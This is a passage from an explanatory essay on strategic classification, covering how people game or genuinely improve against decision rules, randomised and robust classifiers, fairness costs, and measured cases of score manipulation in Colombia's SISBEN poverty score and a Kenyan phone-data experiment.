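A designer can also deliberately reveal only part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that announces its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both are prepared either way, while those who are good at only one must study the other or risk being tested on it. In the model, Jury publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and cautious applicants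 change their features only if they can satisfy every rule in the set.

On artificial data, a classifier that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate once people responded, while one that allowed for gaming and published its rule was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The data suited the method, because Hikri and Rosenfeld had used three straight lines to decide who was qualified, and three simple rules could reproduce them. They also proved that keeping only the pass mark vague achieves much less, because it has the same effect as making gaming harder. In their experiments, an intermediate amount of ambiguity generally gave the best results.

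Other models study how people use partial information about the rule. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, compare people who take a noisy hint about the rule at face value with people who weigh it against what they already believed. The first group wastes effort on features that barely count, and those who can change their features most easily may waste the most. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, by Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a decision-maker announces a few fairness requirements it might be applying, and applicants work out the real one over several rounds from the decisions they get. In the paper's experiments, this led to smaller gaps between groups and more qualified people getting in than either full disclosure or full secrecy.

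### People who respond imperfectly, and more than once

Contestant always finds the best reply, but real applicants often don't. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) report user studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* in which people's responses to an algorithm were consistent with misjudging how much each feature counts. People who misjudge this may put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their mistakes can help the firm if unqualified people waste their effort, but can also leave it worse off than if applicants were perfectly rational.

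The threshold of 7 shows how the harm could arise, because it is set on the assumption that every qualified person between 5 and 7 will buy exactly enough points to reach it. If one of them stops at 6.9, Jury wrongly rejects a qualified person. Podimata reports that in 2021 Jagadeesan and colleagues found standard methods brittle for similar reasons, and proposed modelling people as if they were responding to a slightly blurred version of the rule. Later work, such as *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), continues to develop more realistic models of applicants.

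The original game also has only one round, whereas banks and universities make decisions every year and can learn from them. In the repeated version, the decision-maker eventually finds out who was qualified, but sees only the features that people chose to present, such as a credit score that the applicant has already worked on. Researchers judge a method by how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule would have. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) extends the model in another direction, to applicants who face several classifiers in turn.

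*A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2024), a set of lecture notes, describes a model in which applicants adapt gradually. The game can settle into either of two outcomes, depending on whether the decision-maker updates the rule faster or slower than applicants adapt to it. In some settings, both sides do better when the decision-maker is faster. Hardt and colleagues' Jury, who commits to a rule and waits for everyone to respond, is at the slow extreme.

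### What a random element can add

When raising a score is very easy, no fixed threshold works. Suppose each point in the 0-to-10 example costs only 0.2, so that it is worthwhile for anyone above 0 to go as high as 10 to get in. Whatever threshold Jury picks, practically everyone gets in, and Jury is wrong about half of them.

Jury can do better by accepting applicants at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 10. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an extra point is worth 0.2, which is exactly what it costs. Nobody gains by changing their score, so everyone shows their true one. On average, Jury accepts 75% of qualified applicants and rejects 75% of unqualified ones, so it is right about 75% of applicants instead of 50%.

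Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, obtained the same improvement, from 50% to 75%, in an even simpler case with only two possible scores. They point out that a fixed rule fails if it needs a threshold higher than anyone can reach, for example if a school that counts books would have to require more than a study can hold. They also proved that if Jury cares about both accuracy and the money that qualified people spend on gaming, then for a broad class of costs, some random rule that gives nobody a reason to game it is at least as good as any other rule.

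A random rule requires Jury to keep a promise it will want to break. Once everyone has shown their true score, Jury could classify them all correctly by ignoring the lottery and accepting everyone who scores 5 or above. If applicants expect this, they will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg proved that, under the same class of costs, any random rule more accurate than every fixed rule tempts Jury in this way.

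They suggest making the features themselves less precise, for example by restricting what information Jury receives. In some of their examples, Jury is more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones, because a small improvement no longer guarantees acceptance. Jury can't undo this as easily, because it never sees the exact scores.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested random rules on data about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud, again with simulated gaming. Their Jury publishes two decision trees (classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions) and picks one at random for each applicant. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a random rule that always picks the same classifier. At the gaming costs that most favoured randomising, the two trees were more accurate than the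 best single tree by 15 percentage points on houses, 8 on credit and 13 on card fraud. Using more than two trees added little.

The gains appeared only when gaming took a moderate amount of effort. If it takes a lot of effort, hardly anyone does it, and if it takes very little, people can satisfy both trees at once. In between, many unqualified people can satisfy either tree but not both, and a 50% chance of acceptance may not be worth the effort.

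Geary and Gouk also compared choosing a tree at random with keeping a single tree secret. At first the secret tree did as well or better. But on the card-fraud data, its advantage had disappeared by the time applicants had shared about 100 decisions, because they could work out which tree it was. The sets of possible rules that Hikri and Rosenfeld propose have the same weakness, although applicants may have to probe the system deliberately to exploit it when gaming is easy. When the tree is chosen at random, applicants can't tell which one they will face, even if they know everything about the procedure.

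The timing of the draw therefore matters. In the repeated game studied in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), the decision-maker draws a rule at random but reveals it before the applicant responds. The applicant can game that rule as easily as a fixed one, so the randomness only stops an opponent from choosing in advance the applicant that the rule handles worst.

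A lottery also treats identical people differently, which may be unlawful in lending or hiring. Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule strict enough to deter gaming also turns away some qualified people, often those least able to game it. They add that applicants would need a reason to trust the draw, such as an audit or a source of random numbers that anyone can check.

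## Telling gaming from genuine improvement

In the Jury and Contestant game, nothing applicants do to raise their scores makes them better qualified. That assumption is reasonable for buying books that go unread, but a child who studies for an entrance exam may become a better pupil. A school that raised its pass mark to cancel out the effect of studying would discourage something it should want.

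### What the change causes

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A response to a classifier is improvement if it changes both the decision and the outcome that the classifier's owner wants to predict, and gaming if it changes only the decision. Applying this to one person requires a counterfactual judgment about whether, given what she was like before, the outcome would have been different if she had changed a particular feature.

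Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code is shared freely. Skilled engineers contribute more, which may be because writing the code builds skill or because people who are already good are more inclined to write it. If the work builds skill, applicants who respond by contributing more become better at the job. If it only reflects skill, they spend the extra time without improving, and the company learns less from the number of contributions than it used to.

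A classifier can encourage genuine improvement even if it doesn't use causes of the outcome. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but exams still get people to study, because studying is often the easiest way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a consequence of the outcome can produce improvement, provided that changing the consequence alone is harder for people than working on a cause of the outcome as well. So a designer has to know how hard each change is for people, as well as what it causes.

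### Three cases near the line

Test preparation is a familiar case in which gaming is hard to tell from improvement. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes a book by Daniel Koretz that lists seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of them: working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. Cheating is plainly gaming. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to classify. For example, a class that moves time from poetry to fractions because the test covers fractions gets better at fractions and worse at poetry. Whether that is improvement depends on what the test was supposed to measure.

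Researchers don't agree about coaching either. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, treat preparation for the SAT, an American college admissions test, as pure gaming, although they mention that the courses also teach some of the content. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, count hours of test preparation as part of the effort people put in, in a model where higher scores bring better outcomes. Whether coaching is gaming or improvement probably varies from course to course. A college could find out by checking whether coached students do better in their degrees than uncoached ones who started at the same level.

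Suppose a borrower pays £2,000 off a credit card the day before a lender checks how much she owes. If she borrows it again the following week, she is no more likely to repay the new loan than before, so the payment was gaming. If she keeps the balance low, her smaller debt may well make her less likely to default, so the payment was a genuine improvement. The lender sees the same figure in both cases. It could instead use her average balance over six months, which would make gaming much harder without making it harder to get out of debt.

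Gaming, as the causal test defines it, can be harmless. Rewriting a CV with the employer's keywords counts as gaming because new words don't give anyone new skills. But suppose an applicant who uses the database language SQL every day has described her ten years of running databases as "records systems", and the employer's filter searches for "SQL". Adding the word would correct the filter's mistake in her case, but would mislead the employer if she had never used SQL.

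The causal test can't settle whether a response is objectionable. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling something "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They also cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can legitimately exercise control over a decision rule, whether or not they improve.

### Rules that make honest effort pay

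Kleinberg and Raghavan asked which rules get people to put their effort where the designer wants it. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several actions, and the designer sees only the features that result.

Suppose a teacher grades a course on a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds two marks to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds three marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework answers adds three marks to the homework alone. If only the test counted, a student who cared only about the grade would cheat. But if the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is then the best choice, even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either mark, and it remains the best choice for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

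If an hour of studying added only one mark to each, no weights would lead the student to study. Twenty minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would earn the same marks and leave 20 minutes to spare.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a rule rewarding higher features can induce the effort the designer wants if and only if people can't replace that effort with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any feature. When such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough, so more complicated rules have no advantage for this purpose. An efficient algorithm can find the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who are unsure how the classifier works.

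Designers should combine measures that honest effort raises together but that people have to fake separately. A restaurant can pay for good reviews, or pay people to record visits on a review site, but better food will bring in both good reviews and visits. Kleinberg and Raghavan are less keen on keeping the rule secret, partly because secrecy favours insiders. A rule whose outcome nobody could influence would prevent gaming, but it would also give people no reason to improve.

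Some bad responses to a classifier don't look like gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare system that scores families partly on their past use of public services, including food aid. Families who fear a high score may avoid help they need.

How much a designer can achieve depends heavily on how easy gaming is. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes a model where people can both game and improve, and some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and gets everyone who can improve to qualify. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people move up and down a series of levels, and when gaming is extremely easy, the designer settles for a rule that gives them no reason to improve.

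### Finding out what causes what

The teacher in the example knows how many marks each activity brings and that studying leads to learning. Miller and colleagues proved that designers need this kind of causal knowledge.

A tool that could design a rule to produce improvement whenever one exists could also identify causes. It would take any set of data and costs and either return such a rule or report that there isn't one. The software company knows that skill and open-source work are directly linked, but not which causes which. It could ask the tool for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their open-source work. The tool would find one if the work builds skill and report that none exists if skill leads to the work, so the company would learn the direction of causation. By repeating this for every linked pair of facts, it could map all the causes in its data, which nobody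 can generally do from past records alone.

Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes. The proof assumes that people can always raise an outcome on average by changing one of its causes, which is true in a broad family of models but not in all. Miller and colleagues add that designers can discover causes, for example through experiments, but are unlikely to succeed by guessing. They cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't make employees more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

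A decision-maker who regularly updates a model may get something like an experiment without setting one up. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that success is predicted by an applicant's school grades and by the make of car the parents drive to the visit day. Suppose grades contribute to success and the car is only a sign of other advantages. If the two are perfectly correlated in the old records, a formula that relies on the car fits those records just as well as one that relies on grades.

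Once the university publishes a formula that counts cars, some families will rent expensive ones. Their children do no better at university than others with the same grades, so the car now predicts less, and the next formula gives it less weight. Applicants who work harder because the formula rewards grades do better at university, which confirms that grades matter. Bechavod and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model, repeatedly updating the formula in this way recovers the true importance of every feature that enough people have changed.

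The university cannot learn the value of a feature that nobody changes. If its first formula happens to encourage work on one useful feature, it may learn that feature's value, give all the others no weight, and never find out that another matters more. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by putting a large weight on an untested feature so that people will try changing it.

The method also requires people to make real changes. A university can't learn from forged grades whether learning more at school helps, because the forgers didn't learn more. The model also assumes that the decision-maker observes everyone's outcome, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

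A lender that knows what causes repayment could base its decisions on those causes alone. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give the example of income, which may affect whether someone repays, and education, which may correlate with repayment only because both reflect family background. They prove that a strict enough rule based only on causes can classify everyone correctly after they respond to it. This requires that hidden factors matter only within a limited range, and that people are willing to change enough to get beyond that range. When those conditions don't hold, ignoring education discards information, and the lender may lose accuracy if few people respond.

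### Who pays for a higher threshold

When Jury can't prevent gaming, it can raise the threshold to compensate, but qualified people then have to reach the higher threshold too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this effect as the social burden, which is the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted, whether or not they would be willing to bear it.

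In the 0-to-10 example, people who start at 5 or above are qualified, each point costs 1, and a threshold of 7 removes all of Jury's mistakes. A qualified person who starts at 5 needs two more points, one who starts at 6 needs one, and anyone above 7 needs none. Those between 5 and 7 therefore pay 1 on average. They make up two fifths of the qualified, so the social burden is

0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If acceptance again means a £400 loan, the qualified people who have to buy points pay £200 each on average, so the average across all qualified people is £80.

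With the threshold at 5, the social burden is zero, but people spend just as much on gaming as they do with the threshold at 7. Unqualified people who start between 3 and 5 do this spending. They are as numerous as the qualified people who start between 5 and 7, and they also spend 1 on average. By moving the threshold to 7, Jury shifts all the spending to qualified people, who shouldn't have to spend anything to get in.

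Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds whenever moving to a position with better prospects takes more effort and moving to a worse one takes none. Under those conditions, any rule that is more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. They recommend considering thresholds in between. A threshold of 6 would cut Jury's mistakes from 20% to 10% at a burden of 0.1, while raising it to 7 would remove the remaining mistakes but add another 0.3 to the burden. An organisation handing out aid after a disaster might stop partway, because its money is limited but the people who qualify are often the least able to meet extra requirements.

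The trade-off between accuracy and burden is weaker when costs are less regular. In experiments on real data, Hikri and Rosenfeld found that models with similar accuracy could impose very different burdens. The most accurate models had consistently lower burdens than those of middling accuracy, so a designer may be able to reduce the burden without losing much accuracy.

Applicants can also harm each other directly. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) point out that if every parent buys books, books become more expensive. If too many applicants from one school claim to be top of the class, the university may audit them all, including the one who really is.

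### When gaming costs some people more

We can add a second group with the same size, spread of scores and standard for being qualified, but whose members face a cost of 2 per point, perhaps because they have less money, less spare time, or nobody to tell them how the system works. Gaming is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2, so they can gain less than one point. With the threshold at 7, those who start above 6 get in, but Jury rejects every qualified member who starts between 5 and 6, which is a fifth of the group's qualified people.

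The right threshold for this group is 6, but at 6 some unqualified members of the low-cost group get in.

| Threshold | Low-cost group: unqualified people who get in | High-cost group: qualified people who miss out | Mistakes among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% of the group | None | 5% |
| 6.5 | 5% of the group | 5% of the group | 5% |
| 7 | None | 10% of the group | 5% |

Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in their model. If Jury must use one rule for everybody, then at any threshold worth considering, the only mistakes it can make are accepting unqualified people from the group that games more easily and rejecting qualified people from the other. In simple cases like this one, all thresholds in the range produce the same total number of mistakes, so Jury can't use accuracy to choose between them, although they treat the two groups very differently.

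Even at a threshold of 6, which accepts every qualified person in both groups, the social burden is 0.1 in the low-cost group and 0.2 in the high-cost group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal acceptance rates among the qualified don't guarantee a small gap in burden. At a threshold of 7, the burdens are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gap grows as Jury raises the threshold to defend against gaming.

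Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers, even if raising a score were equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so their analysis is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

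Hu and colleagues proved that subsidies, which seem an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose Jury uses a threshold of 6 and then offers to pay half the high-cost group's expenses. A point now costs everyone 1, so Jury can raise the threshold to 7 and make no mistakes. A member of the high-cost group who starts at 5.5 used to pay 1 for half a point and now pays 1.50 for a point and a half. One who starts at 6 used to pay nothing and now pays 1. Nobody in the group pays less than before. In the low-cost group, unqualified people lose their places and qualified people have to buy more points. Only Jury can gain, and only if the subsidy costs it less than its mistakes did. Hu and colleagues note that a conscientious decision-maker can prevent this by classifying people as it did before the subsidy.

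### When a response does no harm

Suppose instead that the points stand for something real, such as months of relevant training, so that anyone who reaches 5 is qualified. With the threshold at 5, everyone who starts above 3 gets in, after training if necessary, and is qualified by the time Jury decides. Jury is now correct to accept the people who start between 3 and 5, who accounted for all of its mistakes when points were fake.

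If Jury treats the training as an attack and sets the threshold at 7, people who start above 5 train until they reach 7. Those who start below 5 would need more training than they can manage, so they remain unqualified. Only 50% of applicants end up qualified, compared with 70% under the lower threshold. Jury couldn't detect this loss by checking its accuracy, which is perfect under both thresholds. Someone who starts at 4 would have trained for a month and qualified under the lower threshold, but has no reason to train under the higher one.

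Many responses fall between genuine improvement, such as training, and gaming, such as buying books without reading them. Shrivastava and colleagues studied a model in which people who move to a new score become as likely to succeed as those who already had that score. They proved that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one that ignores people's responses and no higher than the one that treats every response as gaming.

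A response to measurement is therefore harmless to the classifier's owner if it produces the outcome the owner wanted, or if it helps a qualified person correct a mistake, as the database worker did with her CV. It may still be unfair. Hu and colleagues warn that unequal access matters even when the effort is genuine, because people with the means to improve will then deserve their places by the classifier's standard, so the inequality will look justified.

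Treating every response as an attack is unfair in a different way. The qualified people between 5 and 6 in the high-cost group don't manipulate anything, because acceptance isn't worth what it would take them to reach 7. Jury rejects them because other people can game the classifier more easily.

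## Two measured cases: a poverty score and phone data

Most of the manipulation costs in these models are guesses, but researchers have measured how people in Colombia and Kenya responded when a score decided who got insurance or money. In Colombia, they found manipulation afterwards in government records, while in Kenya they paid people to manipulate a score and recorded what those people did.

### Colombia's poverty score

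In the early 1990s the Colombian government began directing more of its social spending to the poor. Incomes are hard to check in developing countries, so interviewers went door to door asking families about their home, utilities, schooling, earnings and household members. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, people who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 for a wider range of help, such as food for the elderly and school subsidies. Colombians call the system SISBEN, its Spanish acronym.

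The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program as a safeguard, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials also received the formula in a presentation that circulated as a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Up to 1997, the distribution of scores had no clear break at the cutoff of 47. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared, with more people just below the cutoff than just above it, and the drop grew until 2003. Economists call this pattern bunching. Honest answers are very unlikely to produce it, because families that score 47 and 48 live in much the same conditions.

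Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They went through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers to see whether the formula had more ways of producing a score below 47 than above it, and found no jump there. Colombia's 1999 recession could have lowered scores in general but would hardly have created a sharp drop at one number. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no reason to look poor, and the distribution of scores was smooth at 47 each time.

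By their rough estimate, three million people in a country of about 40 million had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, judging by the household surveys. The cost came to about 7% of the health and social security budget. If all three million received benefits, along with everyone who really qualified, about one beneficiary in four was ineligible.

### Who changed the scores?

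A family could lie to the interviewer, an interviewer or data-entry clerk could alter the answers, or a politician could tell someone else to do it. Camacho and Conover had heard various stories, including some about families who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the visit. They think involvement by local politicians best explains the pattern, though they don't rule out the other explanations.

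The timing partly supports them. Families had a reason to look poor from the beginning, but the cliff appeared only once officials had the formula. Lies told without the formula would have lowered scores generally, with no reason to stop at 47. An official could have passed the formula on to interviewers or families, though, so the timing shows that the formula mattered but not who used it.

When many families give almost identical answers, it is harder to blame the families. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of families did so in a given month, and found about 415,000 people in such families. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. Interviews for 91% of them took place after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different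 neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The records list the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk for all of them.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official ones. This suggests that whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the answers, from which the program then calculated a lower score. Some cases were clumsier, such as whole-number scores that the formula can't produce.

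The cliff also seems to be linked to elections. Before 1998, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. After officials learned the formula, these spikes disappeared and the cliff appeared. It was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close. An increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness went with a cliff 0.18 standard deviations larger. This link held for interviews in the six months before an election, but not for the six months before that or for the same months a year earlier. The cliff was also somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or there were more community organisations, though these links were weaker. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or prepare to run again later.

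Hamilton College's *Conover Publishes Paper* quotes the abstract of the 2011 journal version, which calls the timing of the interviews "strategic" and the later cliff "corrupt". The case for central organisation is very strong for the 45,000 people with a score of 31 but weaker for the whole three million, because people with suspiciously similar answers make up only about a seventh of that total. The rest could include many families who lied on their own initiative, perhaps with advice from someone who had seen the pamphlet.

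Colombia introduced a second version of SISBEN in 2003, with a new questionnaire, a secret formula and limits on interviewing before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that found that individuals manipulated this version too.

### Paying Kenyans to look like high earners

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that collects similar data, such as when people call and text, which apps they use and how much battery they have left. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, for example that they had a high income or did well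 on an intelligence test.

The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. A survey at enrolment had recorded participants' income and other characteristics, so the researchers could work out which phone habits predicted these characteristics.

In other weeks the app offered a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change by comparing people with different offers. In their model, each extra action is a little more trouble than the last, and people stop when the next one would cost them more than it pays. In the simplest case this gives

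extra actions per week = reward per action ÷ cost parameter.

With rewards in US cents, the estimated cost parameter was 0.48 for making a call and 0.035 for sending a text. A reward of one cent per call should therefore produce about two extra calls a week, and a reward of one cent per text about 29 extra texts. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

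Some of these estimates are imprecise. A simpler analysis estimated that people sent 24.5 more texts for each cent of reward, but the standard error was 16, so the true figure could be far lower or higher. The evidence that rewards changed behaviour across the whole set of tasks is much stronger.

### Building the robust rule

The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of features and drops the less useful ones. LASSO chooses weights that predict income well from people's normal behaviour, while the robust method chooses weights that should still predict it well after people have responded to them. For each candidate set of weights, the robust method uses the estimated costs to predict how people would change their behaviour, then calculates the error that would remain. The researchers limited both rules to three features, partly so that participants could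 read them on a small screen.

These are the two rules for guessing income, with payments in US cents.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Cost parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base payment | 301.1 | 304.6 | |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Each evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

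Under the ordinary rule, a participant gains 0.395 cents for each text they don't send. Dividing that by 0.035 gives the model's predicted drop for a typical person, about 11 texts a week. The robust rule pays only 0.107 cents per unsent text, which reduces the predicted drop to about three. Its weight on calls, which are harder to change, is only slightly lower than the ordinary rule's.

If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could lower the base payment, much as Jury raised the threshold in the 0-to-10 example. But some people are better at gaming the rule than others, so a low earner who does it well can look like a high earner who doesn't try. Much of the robust rule's advantage came from allowing for these differences.

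A simpler defence is to drop every feature that people can easily change. In the researchers' simulations, this did worse than the robust method because it also threw away useful information. Another common approach is to retrain the ordinary rule each time people adapt. In simulations, this nearly matched the robust method after about four rounds but then got worse. When the task was to guess intelligence, it eventually did worse than never retraining the rule.

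### The price of transparency

In the last stage, the researchers randomly gave participants either an ordinary or a robust rule, and either hid it or disclosed it. Participants with a hidden rule knew only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. Those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders. In one example from the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the payment started at 200 shillings. It fell by 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent and by another 1 shilling for every 10 evening texts, and rose by 5 shillings for every 10 calls made.

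The researchers measured the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid, given their real characteristics. These are the averages over eight characteristics, in US dollars.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changes their behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Observed with the rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed with the rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

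Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead gave an error of $4.13, 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. Björkegren and colleagues call the increase over the hidden ordinary rule the cost of transparency, and the robust method cut it by 59%. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by about 11%, from $3.71. If nobody had changed their behaviour, the robust rule's error would have been about 8 cents higher than the ordinary rule's.

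The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance when all eight characteristics are combined (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule's error was 19 cents lower, but with only 90 and 74 weekly observations for the two rules, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Some of the eight characteristics are themselves measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a participant sent in the first week, and people can probably fake those more easily than income.

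Both income rules were also inaccurate to begin with. In the researchers' regression, phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was slightly larger than the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much disclosure adds to a rule's errors than about whether phone data can identify high earners.

People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour lowered people's payments when the rule was hidden, while 75% raised them when it was disclosed, although many of the individual estimates were too noisy to be conclusive.

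A lender can't easily make a disclosed rule secret again, so it might want to predict the effect of disclosure first. The researchers' model, using only the costs from the earlier rounds, predicted an increase of 9.8% for the robust rule, close to the observed 9.3%. It did much worse on the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when it was actually $4.64. This suggests the model is more useful for choosing between rules than for predicting how badly a vulnerable one will fail.

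The researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. Their guesses correlated at 0.30 with the costs from the experiment. In simulations, a rule built on these guesses recovered most of the robust rule's advantage for income but made almost no difference for intelligence. Asking people is much cheaper than running an experiment, but these results make it a doubtful substitute.

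The team has revised its analysis several times. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) combined only three characteristics and put the cost of transparency at 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the robust one. The main result has changed little since, although the 2020 version reported a correlation of 0.75 between the survey guesses and the measured costs. The paper became *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and later took its present title. All these versions analyse the same experiment, so their agreement isn't an independent replication.

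### How the two cases compare

Kenyan participants had less than a week to respond to each rule, with a calculator to help them. In Colombia, the cliff appeared the year after officials began to receive the formula, and was still growing five years later. Interviewers generally visited each household only once, which may explain part of that delay.

Knowing the formula mattered in both countries, but different people needed it. The Kenyan participants could change their own behaviour as soon as they saw the rule. In Colombia, the people best placed to manipulate scores worked inside the system. They had run interviews since 1994 without needing the formula, because the central government's program calculated the scores. Once they had it, keeping it from the public wouldn't have stopped them. They didn't all need to understand it, because once one clerk had found a set of answers that produced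 a score of 31, the same answers would work for any number of families.

The obstacles to gaming also differed. A Kenyan who wanted to change their phone data more had to make more calls or give up more texts, and each step was harder than the last. This roughly matches the assumption in the theory of strategic classification, and it is why changing the weights helped. A Colombian clerk could type in the answers for a score of 31 as easily as those for 47. The main deterrent was the risk of getting caught, which probably depended more on how many records the clerk changed than on how far each score fell. Lowering the cutoff would have done little to stop a clerk with that kind of access, but checking for repeated answers would have exposed the 45,000 interviews immediately.

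The two estimates can't be used to compare how much accuracy each system lost. The Colombian estimate is the number of people whose scores changed, three million, while the Kenyan one is a 23% increase in payment error. That increase doesn't mean that 23% of participants gamed the app.

The Colombian records also can't show whether the people who gained were undeserving. In the 1993 survey, people who scored 47 had an average monthly income of about $49 per family member, adjusted for prices, compared with $36 for those who scored 25 or less. Someone just above the cutoff was still poor. Camacho and Conover accept that lowering the scores of people in need could have done good, although the money might otherwise have gone to even poorer people.

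The Kenyan experiment can't measure how often people would try to game a lender's app without being asked. The rewards invited participants to manipulate the app, nobody penalised them, and when they joined they had discussed ways of changing their phone use. The experiment may also understate what a determined fraudster can do. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about one who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

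An experiment in Indonesia comes closer to measuring unprompted manipulation, since nobody had offered to pay people to misreport. According to the 2020 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper, Banerjee and colleagues added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer. But Banerjee and colleagues called their paper *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, so they evidently didn't think the overall damage was large.

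## Age checks, hiring filters and AI reviewers

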